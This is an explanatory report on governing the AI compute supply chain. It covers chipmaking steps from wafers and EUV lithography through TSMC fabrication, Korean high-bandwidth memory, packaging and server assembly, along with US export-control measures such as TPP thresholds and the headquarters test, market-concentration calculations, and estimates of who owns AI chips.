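# Governing the AI supply chain, from Asian chip factories to cloud tokens

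## How AI computing power is made, sold and measured

The AI supply chain is the network of companies that turn chip designs, silicon, machinery and electricity into computing power for artificial intelligence, known as compute, and sell it. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model's weights) until its output improves. They need more to run the trained model for users, which is called inference. Both stages depend on AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the US firm Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has used export law to limit who can obtain the most powerful of these chips, mainly targeting China.

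### From chip design to tokens

A chip begins as a design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or its rival AMD combine their own circuits with ready-made blocks licensed from other firms, and use specialised software to lay out, simulate and check the result. The factory that will make the chip supplies another software tool, the process design kit, which keeps the design within the limits of what the factory's machines can print. The finished design is a set of files. Producing it takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Most designers of AI chips own no factory. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips, mainly for their own data centres.

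Other companies supply the factories with silicon wafers, chemicals and machines, which they make from precision parts and raw materials. The machine that matters most in policy debates is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography system, which uses light of very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells these systems.

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. It takes blank wafers and design files and produces wafers covered with finished processor dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the calculating. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the processor dies for AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron separately make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

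Packaging plants join processor dies and memory stacks into one unit. Testing then screens out defective units. Foundries long left both jobs to outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) companies such as ASE and Amkor for ordinary chips. The OECD finds that TSMC, Samsung and Intel are doing more of this work themselves for AI chips.

A finished chip is of little use alone, so server makers mount several on a board and add ordinary processors, storage, power supplies and network connections. The standard server for Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts most often use for comparison, holds four or eight. After assembly, the goods that cross borders are mostly computers with AI chips inside, and export rules have to cover both the chips and the computers.

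A data centre uses servers, electricity, cooling and fibre-optic connections to produce computation, along with a lot of heat. Its owner may keep the computation or rent it out. Customers who rent it send programs and data over a network and get results back without touching the hardware. The sellers include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as specialists such as CoreWeave. Even most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the sector.

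Tokens, the small units of text used to count and price a model's input and output, come last in the supply chain. A developer runs its model on chips it owns or rents, and charges customers for both the tokens they send and the tokens the model generates. The buyer receives neither a chip nor a model, so these sales are awkward to regulate through export controls, which work best on transfers of physical objects.

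"Chain" is also a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model developers and used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to trace ties among about 9,700 organisations. It concludes that the structure is better understood as a network. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, rents out compute and trains models, so a rule for cloud providers and a rule for model developers can apply to the same company. Money also flows both ways between suppliers and customers. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, has invested in it, and has agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. Because it relies on public documents, the map misses private deals. Its coverage is densest around the large model developers, so it is probably a better guide to the cloud end of the network than to the factories.

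### Why governments act on compute

Compute is an attractive target for governments that want to influence AI, compared with data, algorithms, skilled people or finished models, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because so few companies can make it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of technical controls, Ansari (2026) treats the first three properties as the standard case for regulating compute, but finds that current rules assume more than anyone can yet check.

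Large AI computing sites can be detected because of their size. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs a grid connection and a large building, so a regulator can look for it in power records or satellite images and require its owner to register it. Finding the site does not reveal what the chips are used for. Ansari notes that a regulator cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation using power readings alone, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

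Computing power is excludable, which means that a supplier can deny someone access to it. A published algorithm or a downloaded model can be copied without limit, but a chip is in one place, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. A regulator can therefore refuse a shipment or require a cloud company to close an account. This power is strongest before the chips are sold. After the sale, export controls depend on someone checking how the buyer uses the chips and whether they move to a third country, and the controls themselves do not provide a way to check either.

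Because compute can be measured, regulators can write numerical thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act applies extra requirements to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A thousand H100s running at their full theoretical 16-bit speed would take about 117 days to perform that many operations, and longer in practice because real workloads run below peak speed. US export rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require licence applicants to add up the computing ratings of all the chips in each item they want to export. Rules based on training compute are weakened by their reliance on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

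*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that monitoring new production is feasible because a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Tracking chips that buyers already have is considerably harder. The concentration of production gives leverage only to governments with legal power over the firms concerned, and that leverage may not last. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The concentration may last no longer than that. One threat to it is a way of making AI chips without giant factories, which *The Closing Window* considers unlikely in the near term.

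Compute is a proxy for what governments care about. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, so a fixed hardware limit restricts capability less over time, even if everyone obeys it.

### Two measures: TPP and the H100-equivalent

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls and goes by BIS, gives this formula:

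**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles the rate because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Datasheets normally include the doubling already, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each input number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.

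Nvidia's datasheet for the main version of the H100 advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Without it, speeds are half as high, according to a footnote in Nvidia (2024). The US rule counts only the speed without sparsity. Half of 1,979 is about 989, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Using the advertised figure would give double the legal value.

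The calculation at 8 bits gives the same TPP, because the H100 works twice as fast on numbers half as long. At 64 bits the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of only 4,288. The rule uses the highest result. The rule's 2023 text set the main control threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's rating.

If the rule had a threshold only for TPP, designers could avoid it by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The rule therefore also sets a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres, counting only the area made with modern, non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 on a 400-square-millimetre die has a density of 6. Its TPP is half the main threshold, but its density exceeds the limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

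The H100-equivalent is a more informal unit that expresses the combined capacity of a mixed stock of chips as a number of H100s. The simplest method is to divide each chip's rating by the H100's. By TPP, the slower plug-in card version of the H100 counts as about 0.76 H100s, and a chip at the 4,800 threshold as about 0.3. Totals depend on the method, however. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that runs at the same speed at both counts for half as many H100-equivalents if analysts compare speeds at 8 bits rather than 16.

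Both measures describe peak arithmetic, but a chip's output is often limited by its memory speed. For example, a model with 40 billion 16-bit weights would fill the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all the weights, which takes about 24 milliseconds at its memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for that token, at roughly two operations per weight, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor is idle for the rest of the time. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users with each pass through the weights, but a chip with faster memory can still produce more tokens than a rival with the same TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) begins to account for this by pairing a TPP limit of 21,000 with a memory-speed limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

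TPP also leaves out networking. Training a large model requires splitting the work among thousands of chips that continuously exchange results, so a thousand well-connected H100s can handle jobs that the same number of scattered ones can't, even though both groups have the same total TPP. Software also affects how much of a chip's rated speed developers can use. Nvidia's CUDA, the programming environment that most AI developers use, helps them get more of that speed out of Nvidia's chips.

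### The vocabulary of export control

The Export Administration Regulations set US export rules for commercial goods. Each entry on their control list has an alphanumeric code, the Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Sellers use the number to determine which destinations require a licence, meaning permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others with a presumption of approval or denial. A presumption of denial is close to a ban. Licence exceptions let a seller go ahead without a licence if the transaction meets set conditions.

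Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers can all trigger the requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The term also covers showing controlled technology, such as chip-design know-how, to a foreign person inside the country. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers any change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a US firm ships servers to Malaysia, that is an export. If the buyer sends them on to Thailand, that is a re-export, and if it sells them to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer.

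Most AI chips are made in Asia, and the foreign direct product rule brings them under US law. The rule covers goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made them, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence even if it has never been in the United States, and its first sale to a buyer in Malaysia can count as a re-export. Obeying local law is no defence, because the US regulations apply alongside the laws of the country where the seller operates.

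Some restrictions apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that may receive specified goods only under licence. BIS can combine a listing with the foreign direct product rule, as it did for two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. Foundries making chips for those companies need a BIS licence before shipping the chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

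Other restrictions depend on the country. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. The chip rules list Macau separately and treat it much the same way.

Since November 2023 the rules have also had a headquarters test, to stop Chinese companies from getting around the country list by taking delivery abroad. A licence is required if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test still applies, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this is true even if the recipient is in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

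The headquarters test is based on who receives the chips, so it does not cover a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent that buys chips and rents them to Chinese customers. To cover such a company, a regulator needs an end-use control, which is a licence requirement that depends on how the item will be used. BIS added one in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies when a seller knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 of combined TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in D:5 countries or Macau. That is the rated capacity of about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

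## Chip fabrication, memory, packaging and assembly in East and Southeast Asia

Nvidia's newest AI computer, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack the size of a large refrigerator that holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia began shipping it in volume in the third quarter of 2026. *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Shipments Surge* (Park, 2026) put the pace in December at more than 1,000 racks a month. Nvidia makes almost none of the hardware itself. The steps from raw silicon to a finished rack take place in Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and a growing list of countries where Taiwanese firms build servers. A government can use one of these steps as a point of control only if buyers cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. That depends on how many suppliers there are and how long a substitute would take, and both vary widely from step to step.

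### Silicon, photoresist and lithography machines

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. The two largest suppliers, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, are Japanese, though companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make wafers too. Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid spread on the wafer before printing, has fewer suppliers. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and a few other Japanese firms make most of the grade used with extreme ultraviolet light. A foundry that switches resist has to retune its exposure and etching steps and check that the chips still work, which can take many months. South Korea's dependence on Japanese suppliers became clear in July 2019, when Japan began to require individual licences for shipments of photoresist and two other chemicals to the country. Korean chipmakers kept their factories running on stocks and on resist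 from Belgium.

A lithography machine then projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto the resist. The factory develops the exposed resist, etches the pattern into the surface or deposits new material, and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. The finest layers need EUV machines, which only ASML sells. ASML and its partners, including the German optics maker Zeiss, took about two decades to go from early research to machines used in volume production. A second supplier starting today would presumably learn from their work, but nobody has shown how much time that would save.

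ASML delivers only a few dozen EUV machines a year, so its output limits how fast any foundry can grow. It also sells a newer version, High-NA, that prints finer detail. Zhang reported in *TSMC Earnings Call* in October 2026 that TSMC plans to adopt High-NA only in 2030, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature enough for volume work. Until then, all of TSMC's expansion depends on the standard EUV machine. The United States and the Netherlands bar sales of both versions to China.

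### Fabrication at TSMC

TSMC makes the silicon for Vera Rubin with its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. Those names refer to generations of technology and no longer to the size of any part of a transistor.

Analysts give very different figures for TSMC's market share, depending on what they count. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4%. TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan. These figures cover every generation of chip, including the cheap controllers in household appliances. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% of a broader market that also includes companies making chips for themselves. The relevant figure for AI is Epoch AI's estimate that TSMC has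 about 90% of the market for the 3- to 5-nanometre processes that AI chips use.

TrendForce says TSMC's capacity at 5/4 and 3 nanometres is fully booked. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, took only about 12% of the world's production at these nodes in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, laptops and other products. AI companies can therefore escape a shortage at these nodes by outbidding phone makers. They have fewer options in memory and packaging, where they already buy nearly all the supply.

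Replacing TSMC would be much slower than outbidding its other customers. Samsung and Intel have advanced factories, and both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung's was a phone processor and Intel's a laptop processor, both far smaller than an AI chip and so much easier to make without defects. To switch to either company, Nvidia would have to redo its chip's physical layout for the new foundry's process and test it again, which usually takes a year or more, and then find a factory with enough spare capacity.

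### How many wafers a million accelerators need

The size of an AI chip explains much about where the shortages fall. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

**N ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)**

Here *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the maximum of about 858 that a standard lithography machine can expose at once. On a 300-millimetre wafer the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

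Like its predecessor Blackwell, each Rubin accelerator joins two dies of roughly this size, so one wafer yields about 31 accelerators if every die works. At that rate, a million accelerators need two million dies, or about 32,000 wafers.

Some dies are defective. In a simple model, the share without a defect is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where *A* is the die's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. If *D* is 0.1, an illustrative value, 44% of the large dies have no defects. That leaves 28 per wafer and raises the requirement to about 71,000 wafers. At the same defect rate, 90% of phone processors measuring 100 square millimetres would have no defects. The real loss on AI chips is smaller than the model implies, because designers build in spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. The H100 is sold with 132 of its 144 processing blocks active.

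Zeng reports that TSMC is targeting 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres. Even the pessimistic figure of 71,000 is less than half of one month's output at that rate.

### High-bandwidth memory from South Korea

Each Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. That is 576 stacks per rack, or 576,000 a month at Park's figure of 1,000 racks. To make a stack, a memory company thins memory dies, drills thousands of vertical connections through them, and bonds about a dozen on top of each other. A base die at the bottom handles traffic to and from the processor. Samsung makes its own HBM4 base dies, but SK Hynix buys them from TSMC, so the memory supply also depends partly on TSMC.

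Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the US company Micron 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may have since overtaken SK Hynix. *Samsung Forecast to Overtake SK Hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein of $8.7 billion for Samsung in the third quarter and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein used a reasonable but rough method, working from South Korean export statistics by region and assuming that exports from a given province come from the company that makes HBM there.

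Samsung's gain shows that an established rival can replace a large part of the leader's supply within a year, but not that a newcomer could. Even SK Hynix, with more experience than anyone, had trouble with signal timing in HBM4, according to TrendForce research that Kwon cites. Its customers gave their approval late, volume production slipped to the third quarter, and the company moved some of its capacity to ordinary memory in the meantime.

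Rising prices for ordinary memory give manufacturers less reason to make HBM, which is harder to produce. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer and phone, and the two compete for the same factories. Counterpoint Research found that the total DRAM market was 385% larger in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. *Third-Quarter DRAM Revenue Rises 24.5%* (Park, 2026) reports, from TrendForce's figures, that orders for ordinary server memory pushed revenue up another 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion. TrendForce expected contract prices, with HBM included, to rise a further 15–20% in the fourth quarter.

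Memory is also the largest part of the cost of building an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the share for processor dies stayed at 13–14%. Packaging accounted for 15% at the end of that period. Most of this memory is Korean, but the processor gets most of the attention in export policy.

### Packaging and testing

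TSMC joins processors to memory with a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The factory places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring much finer than any circuit board can carry. It then cuts the interposer wafer into units and mounts each on a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board that connects the unit to the rest of the server. A Rubin unit has ten main parts, two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If each part joins correctly 99% of the time, about 10% of the finished units will be faulty, and each faulty unit can waste all eight of its expensive memory stacks.

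TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI estimates from trade reports that it was 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Zeng gives a target of 125,000. Despite this growth, packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, according to an automated summary of TSMC's July 2026 earnings call by the software company VectorShift.

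Package size is part of the reason. According to Zhang, TSMC's largest package in volume production has five times the area of a single lithography exposure, or about 4,300 square millimetres. At most 12 squares of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. A million such packages would need about 83,000 interposer wafers, two-thirds of a month's output at the target rate. Making their processor dies would take about a fifth of a month's output at TSMC's 3-nanometre target rate. Not every accelerator needs a package that large, but designers keep making packages bigger, and TSMC is developing versions with nine and fourteen times the area of a single exposure.

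The best evidence on which shortage matters most comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a public dataset covering 2024 and 2025. Its researchers estimated how many chips each designer produced, multiplied by the parts in each chip, and divided by the world supply of those parts. They shifted the dates to allow for production time, since a factory makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. In 2025, the four large designers accounted for over 90% of both CoWoS capacity and HBM, compared with 12% of advanced logic.

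The estimates depend on inferred prices and yields, and they leave out Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and several smaller designers. Errors from these sources could move the results by several points, but could hardly close a gap between 12% and 90%. The age of the data is a bigger concern, because AI demand has grown in 2026 and TSMC has since also run short of 3-nanometre capacity, so fabrication may now be a tighter limit than it was.

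Nvidia has responded by paying for its suppliers' factories in advance. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, described deals with six companies for capacity in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia added more in November, and the text of its announcement in Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) gives dates that show how long new capacity takes:

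- **Packaging.** SPIL of Taiwan will add lines for interposers, assembly and testing, with multibillion-dollar funding from Nvidia. The contracted increase is due by mid-2029, more than two and a half years after the announcement. Amkor will expand in Arizona and South Korea under agreements worth nearly $3 billion.
- **Substrates.** Kinsus of Taiwan plans to raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027 and the full addition in the third quarter of 2028. Ibiden of Japan, Unimicron of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea are the other main suppliers. All of them depend on an insulating film that comes almost entirely from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, better known for food seasoning.
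- **Testing.** King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) of Taiwan is Nvidia's named partner. Nvidia expects testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027, which suggests that this step is quicker to expand than the others.

These contracts also make it harder for anyone else to enter the market. A company with a good chip design but no reserved packaging capacity may have to wait years to produce the chip in quantity.

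Intel offers the most serious alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Its EMIB method puts small silicon bridges only where two chips meet, instead of using a full interposer, which lowers the cost and allows larger packages. Kwon (2026), in *Intel Completes HBM Validation for Three Memory Makers*, reported that Intel had tested the newest version, EMIB-T, with HBM from three memory makers and would begin full volume production in 2027. The first customer had finished its design, and Intel was making early units. Intel says its package, at nine times the area of a single lithography exposure, is the largest any company has put into production. Microsoft announced in November that it would use EMIB for its own AI chip. EMIB-T was not yet available in volume in December 2026, and TSMC could still make the processor dies that go into it.

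### Server assembly

Finished GPUs go to contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, the best known. They build the boards, racks and cooling systems in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia, and Foxconn also has plants in Europe. Assembly is the easiest step in the chain to move because a new server line needs a building, power, trained staff and test equipment, but no machine that only one company can supply. According to Park, Nvidia took only a month to go from the first production rack of Vera Rubin to a delivery. Nvidia and Foxconn also plan to sell a shipping container holding seven racks, with 504 GPUs in total, which Nvidia says can be running at a prepared site in as little as 14 days.

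Counts of servers and counts of chips do not always agree. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that the Japanese bank Nomura cut its estimate of Rubin-family units for 2026 to 1.63 million because of production constraints. Nvidia's figure of at least a thousand racks a month implies a minimum of 72,000 GPUs a month, or 432,000 over six months. That figure leaves out smaller servers, and Nomura may be counting packaged chips that are not yet in racks. Regulators counting advanced chips would have to decide whether to count them after packaging or once they are installed in servers.

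### What Southeast Asia makes

Southeast Asia has packaged chips for more than fifty years. Intel opened a plant in Penang, Malaysia, in 1972, and many other companies followed. *Penang moves up value chain; Galatek flags deep-tech, IP hurdles* (Shu, 2026) describes the area's long history in assembly, testing and packaging and its recent record investment.

Most of this work has little to do with AI accelerators. The plants attach a single die to a metal frame or simple substrate, seal it in plastic and test it. The chips go into cars, phones, appliances and power supplies. In Vietnam, Intel handles processors for personal computers at one of its largest assembly and test sites, in Ho Chi Minh City, and Amkor has a newer plant near Hanoi. In the Philippines, Texas Instruments, Amkor and others mostly package and test analogue and power chips. A server needs dozens of such parts, so a long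 stoppage would hurt AI companies too, but many plants elsewhere can do similar work.

The part that concerns AI chips is smaller and growing quickly. Shu (2026), in *Southeast Asia shifts from test-and-pack to multi-center advanced packaging hub*, found that companies were moving to Southeast Asia to get more capacity for AI chips and to depend less on either the United States or China. Her sources work in the industry and have a stake in this account, but other evidence supports it.

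Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion over two years, starting in 2027, on equipment and automation for its advanced packaging complex in Penang, Malaysia, as Kwon reported in the article on EMIB-T. The advanced packaging factory there is 99% built. A separate assembly and test plant began early operations in 2026 and will formally open in January 2027.

Trade figures suggest that AI work has already begun in Malaysia. In September 2026, 22% of South Korea's HBM exports went there, according to Kwon's report of the Bernstein study. Bernstein believes that much of this memory came from SK Hynix. An HBM stack must be joined to a processor before it can be used, so shipments on this scale suggest either that advanced packaging takes place in Malaysia or that a warehouse there supplies packaging plants elsewhere. Export statistics record only the first destination, so they cannot show which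 explanation is correct.

Malaysia also builds servers. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese supplier to the large cloud companies, has a plant in the southern state of Johor, close to many of the country's new data centres.

In **Singapore**, Micron makes flash memory, which stores data in servers and phones. In January 2025 it broke ground on a $7 billion plant there to package HBM. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking equipment, assembles tools in Singapore and ships them to foundries worldwide. UMC and GlobalFoundries run factories there for older generations of chips.

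**Thailand** supplies circuit boards, power supplies and hard drives, and Taiwanese companies such as Quanta assemble servers there. None of this requires advanced chipmaking, but US re-export rules apply to the assemblers if the finished servers contain controlled AI chips.

The distinction matters to anyone who writes or enforces those rules, because a shipment labelled "integrated circuits" from Penang is far more likely to contain parts for cars than AI accelerators. A customs service that treated all the region's chip trade as suspect would spend nearly all its time on ordinary goods.

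### Measuring the concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

For HBM, Counterpoint's shares for the second quarter of 2026 give:

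**50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913**

The rounded shares add up to 101%, and scaling them down to 100% lowers the index to about 3,840. A year earlier the index was 4,762, so Samsung's recovery has made the market less concentrated. The index may not fall much further. The bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of HBM capacity in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%, according to Kwon. If Micron supplies the remainder, the index will be about 3,600.

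For leading-edge fabrication, TSMC's 90% share alone contributes 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The other 10% adds at most 100, if it all belongs to one firm, so the index is between 8,100 and 8,200. For foundries of all generations, it is about 5,350, based on TrendForce's figures.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is about 2.6 for HBM and 1.2 for leading-edge fabrication. The calculation treats companies as independent, but a government can give orders to every company in its territory, and SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean. Grouping the HBM shares by the country of each company's headquarters gives an index of 83² + 18², or 7,213, which is much closer to the figure for fabrication. If the South Korean government cut off a buyer, that buyer could not switch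 from one Korean supplier to the other, as it could in a dispute with a single company, and would have only Micron left.

### Production in Arizona, Japan and elsewhere

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, found it increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips in July 2026 and contributing to the company's profits. It is the only one of TSMC's new foreign factories that makes processors for advanced AI chips. The dates for the others come from Chen, Zhang and the research firm TrendForce:

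| TSMC site | Process | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first factory | 4 nm | In production | Chen |
| Arizona, second factory | 3 nm | Built; tools going in; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 | Zhang |
| Arizona, third factory | More advanced | Tools due from September 2027 | Chen |
| Arizona, fourth factory | More advanced | Site preparation | Chen |
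| Japan, second factory | 3 nm | Volume production due in 2028 | TrendForce |
| Tainan, Taiwan, new factory | 3 nm | Volume production due in the first half of 2027 | TrendForce |
| Tainan, Taiwan, further factory | 3 nm | Announced in October 2026; volume production due in the first half of 2028 | Zhang |

The last row shows that TSMC expects to go from announcement to volume production in Tainan, Taiwan, in less than two years, compared with more than four for its first Arizona factory. TSMC should build later American factories faster now that it has local staff and suppliers, and it has already brought forward the start date of the second.

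Nvidia still depends on Taiwan to package its Arizona-made chips. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported in July that every Blackwell die from Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging. To reduce this dependence, Nvidia agreed in July to prepay Amkor $1.5 billion for packaging and testing in Arizona, according to *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of late 2025, Amkor planned to start production there in early 2028. Even then, the memory would mostly come from South Korea. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, which it plans to open in 2028, but it will make the memory dies in South Korea.

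Intel also makes leading-edge chips in Arizona, including the laptop processor that TechInsights counts among the first 2-nanometre products, but it does not yet make AI accelerators there.

Japan's progress is more modest so far. TSMC's first factory there, in Kumamoto, has been in production since late 2024, but it makes older types of chip for cameras, cars and industrial equipment. Rapidus, which the Japanese government backs heavily, aims to begin volume production at 2 nanometres in 2027 but has yet to show that it can do so at a commercial yield. In Germany, TSMC and its partners are building a factory in Dresden that will also make older types of chip.

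A chip factory depends on hundreds of nearby suppliers and thousands of experienced engineers, and most of them are still in Taiwan. Building up that base elsewhere takes time, which seems to be a bigger obstacle to TSMC's expansion abroad than cost. According to VectorShift's summary, TSMC's foreign factories lower its gross margin by 2–3 percentage points in their early years and 3–4 points later. TSMC can afford that, since its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

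Over the next few years, TSMC intends to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Zhang, so about 70% of the new sites will be in Taiwan. It is also studying a site in Texas. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond would eventually be in Arizona. If it reaches that goal, an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would do less damage than it would today. But the concentration index for fabrication would not change, because TSMC would own the factories in both places.

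## Who owns and uses the world's AI chips

Once a server reaches a data centre, control over its chips depends on who owns them, where they are, who uses them, and which country's law binds the owner. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips and OpenAI uses them, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site. All four companies are American, so this division matters little to the US government. It matters more when Oracle rents chips to Chinese customers, reportedly from data centres outside China. Oracle owns those chips and must obey US law wherever it operates, but the chips are in another country and a Chinese company decides what to compute on them.

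A country's "share of AI compute" can therefore mean the chips its companies own or the chips on its soil. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where companies are headquartered and where they operate across the whole supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in it, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing, and its own companies hold one. They argue that neither a headquarters nor a local plant is enough to give a government control.

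### Estimating ownership

Few companies say how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI works from the sellers' side. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Google and Amazon kept nearly all the chips they designed up to the end of 2025, which makes those easy to assign. Nvidia has many customers, and Epoch AI divides its sales in several steps:

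1. Nvidia regularly states what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. The figure is usually about half.
2. Financial analysts estimate each company's part. Their figures for 2024 average 19% of Nvidia's total revenue for Microsoft. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was a little over 21%.
3. Epoch AI compares the result with each buyer's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in the middle of an AI building boom. Epoch AI considered that unlikely and raised the share to about 13%.
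4. Large buyers get a discount, so their money buys more chips. If they account for a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than others, they get (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. With *h* at 50% and *d* at 10%, that is about 1.06.

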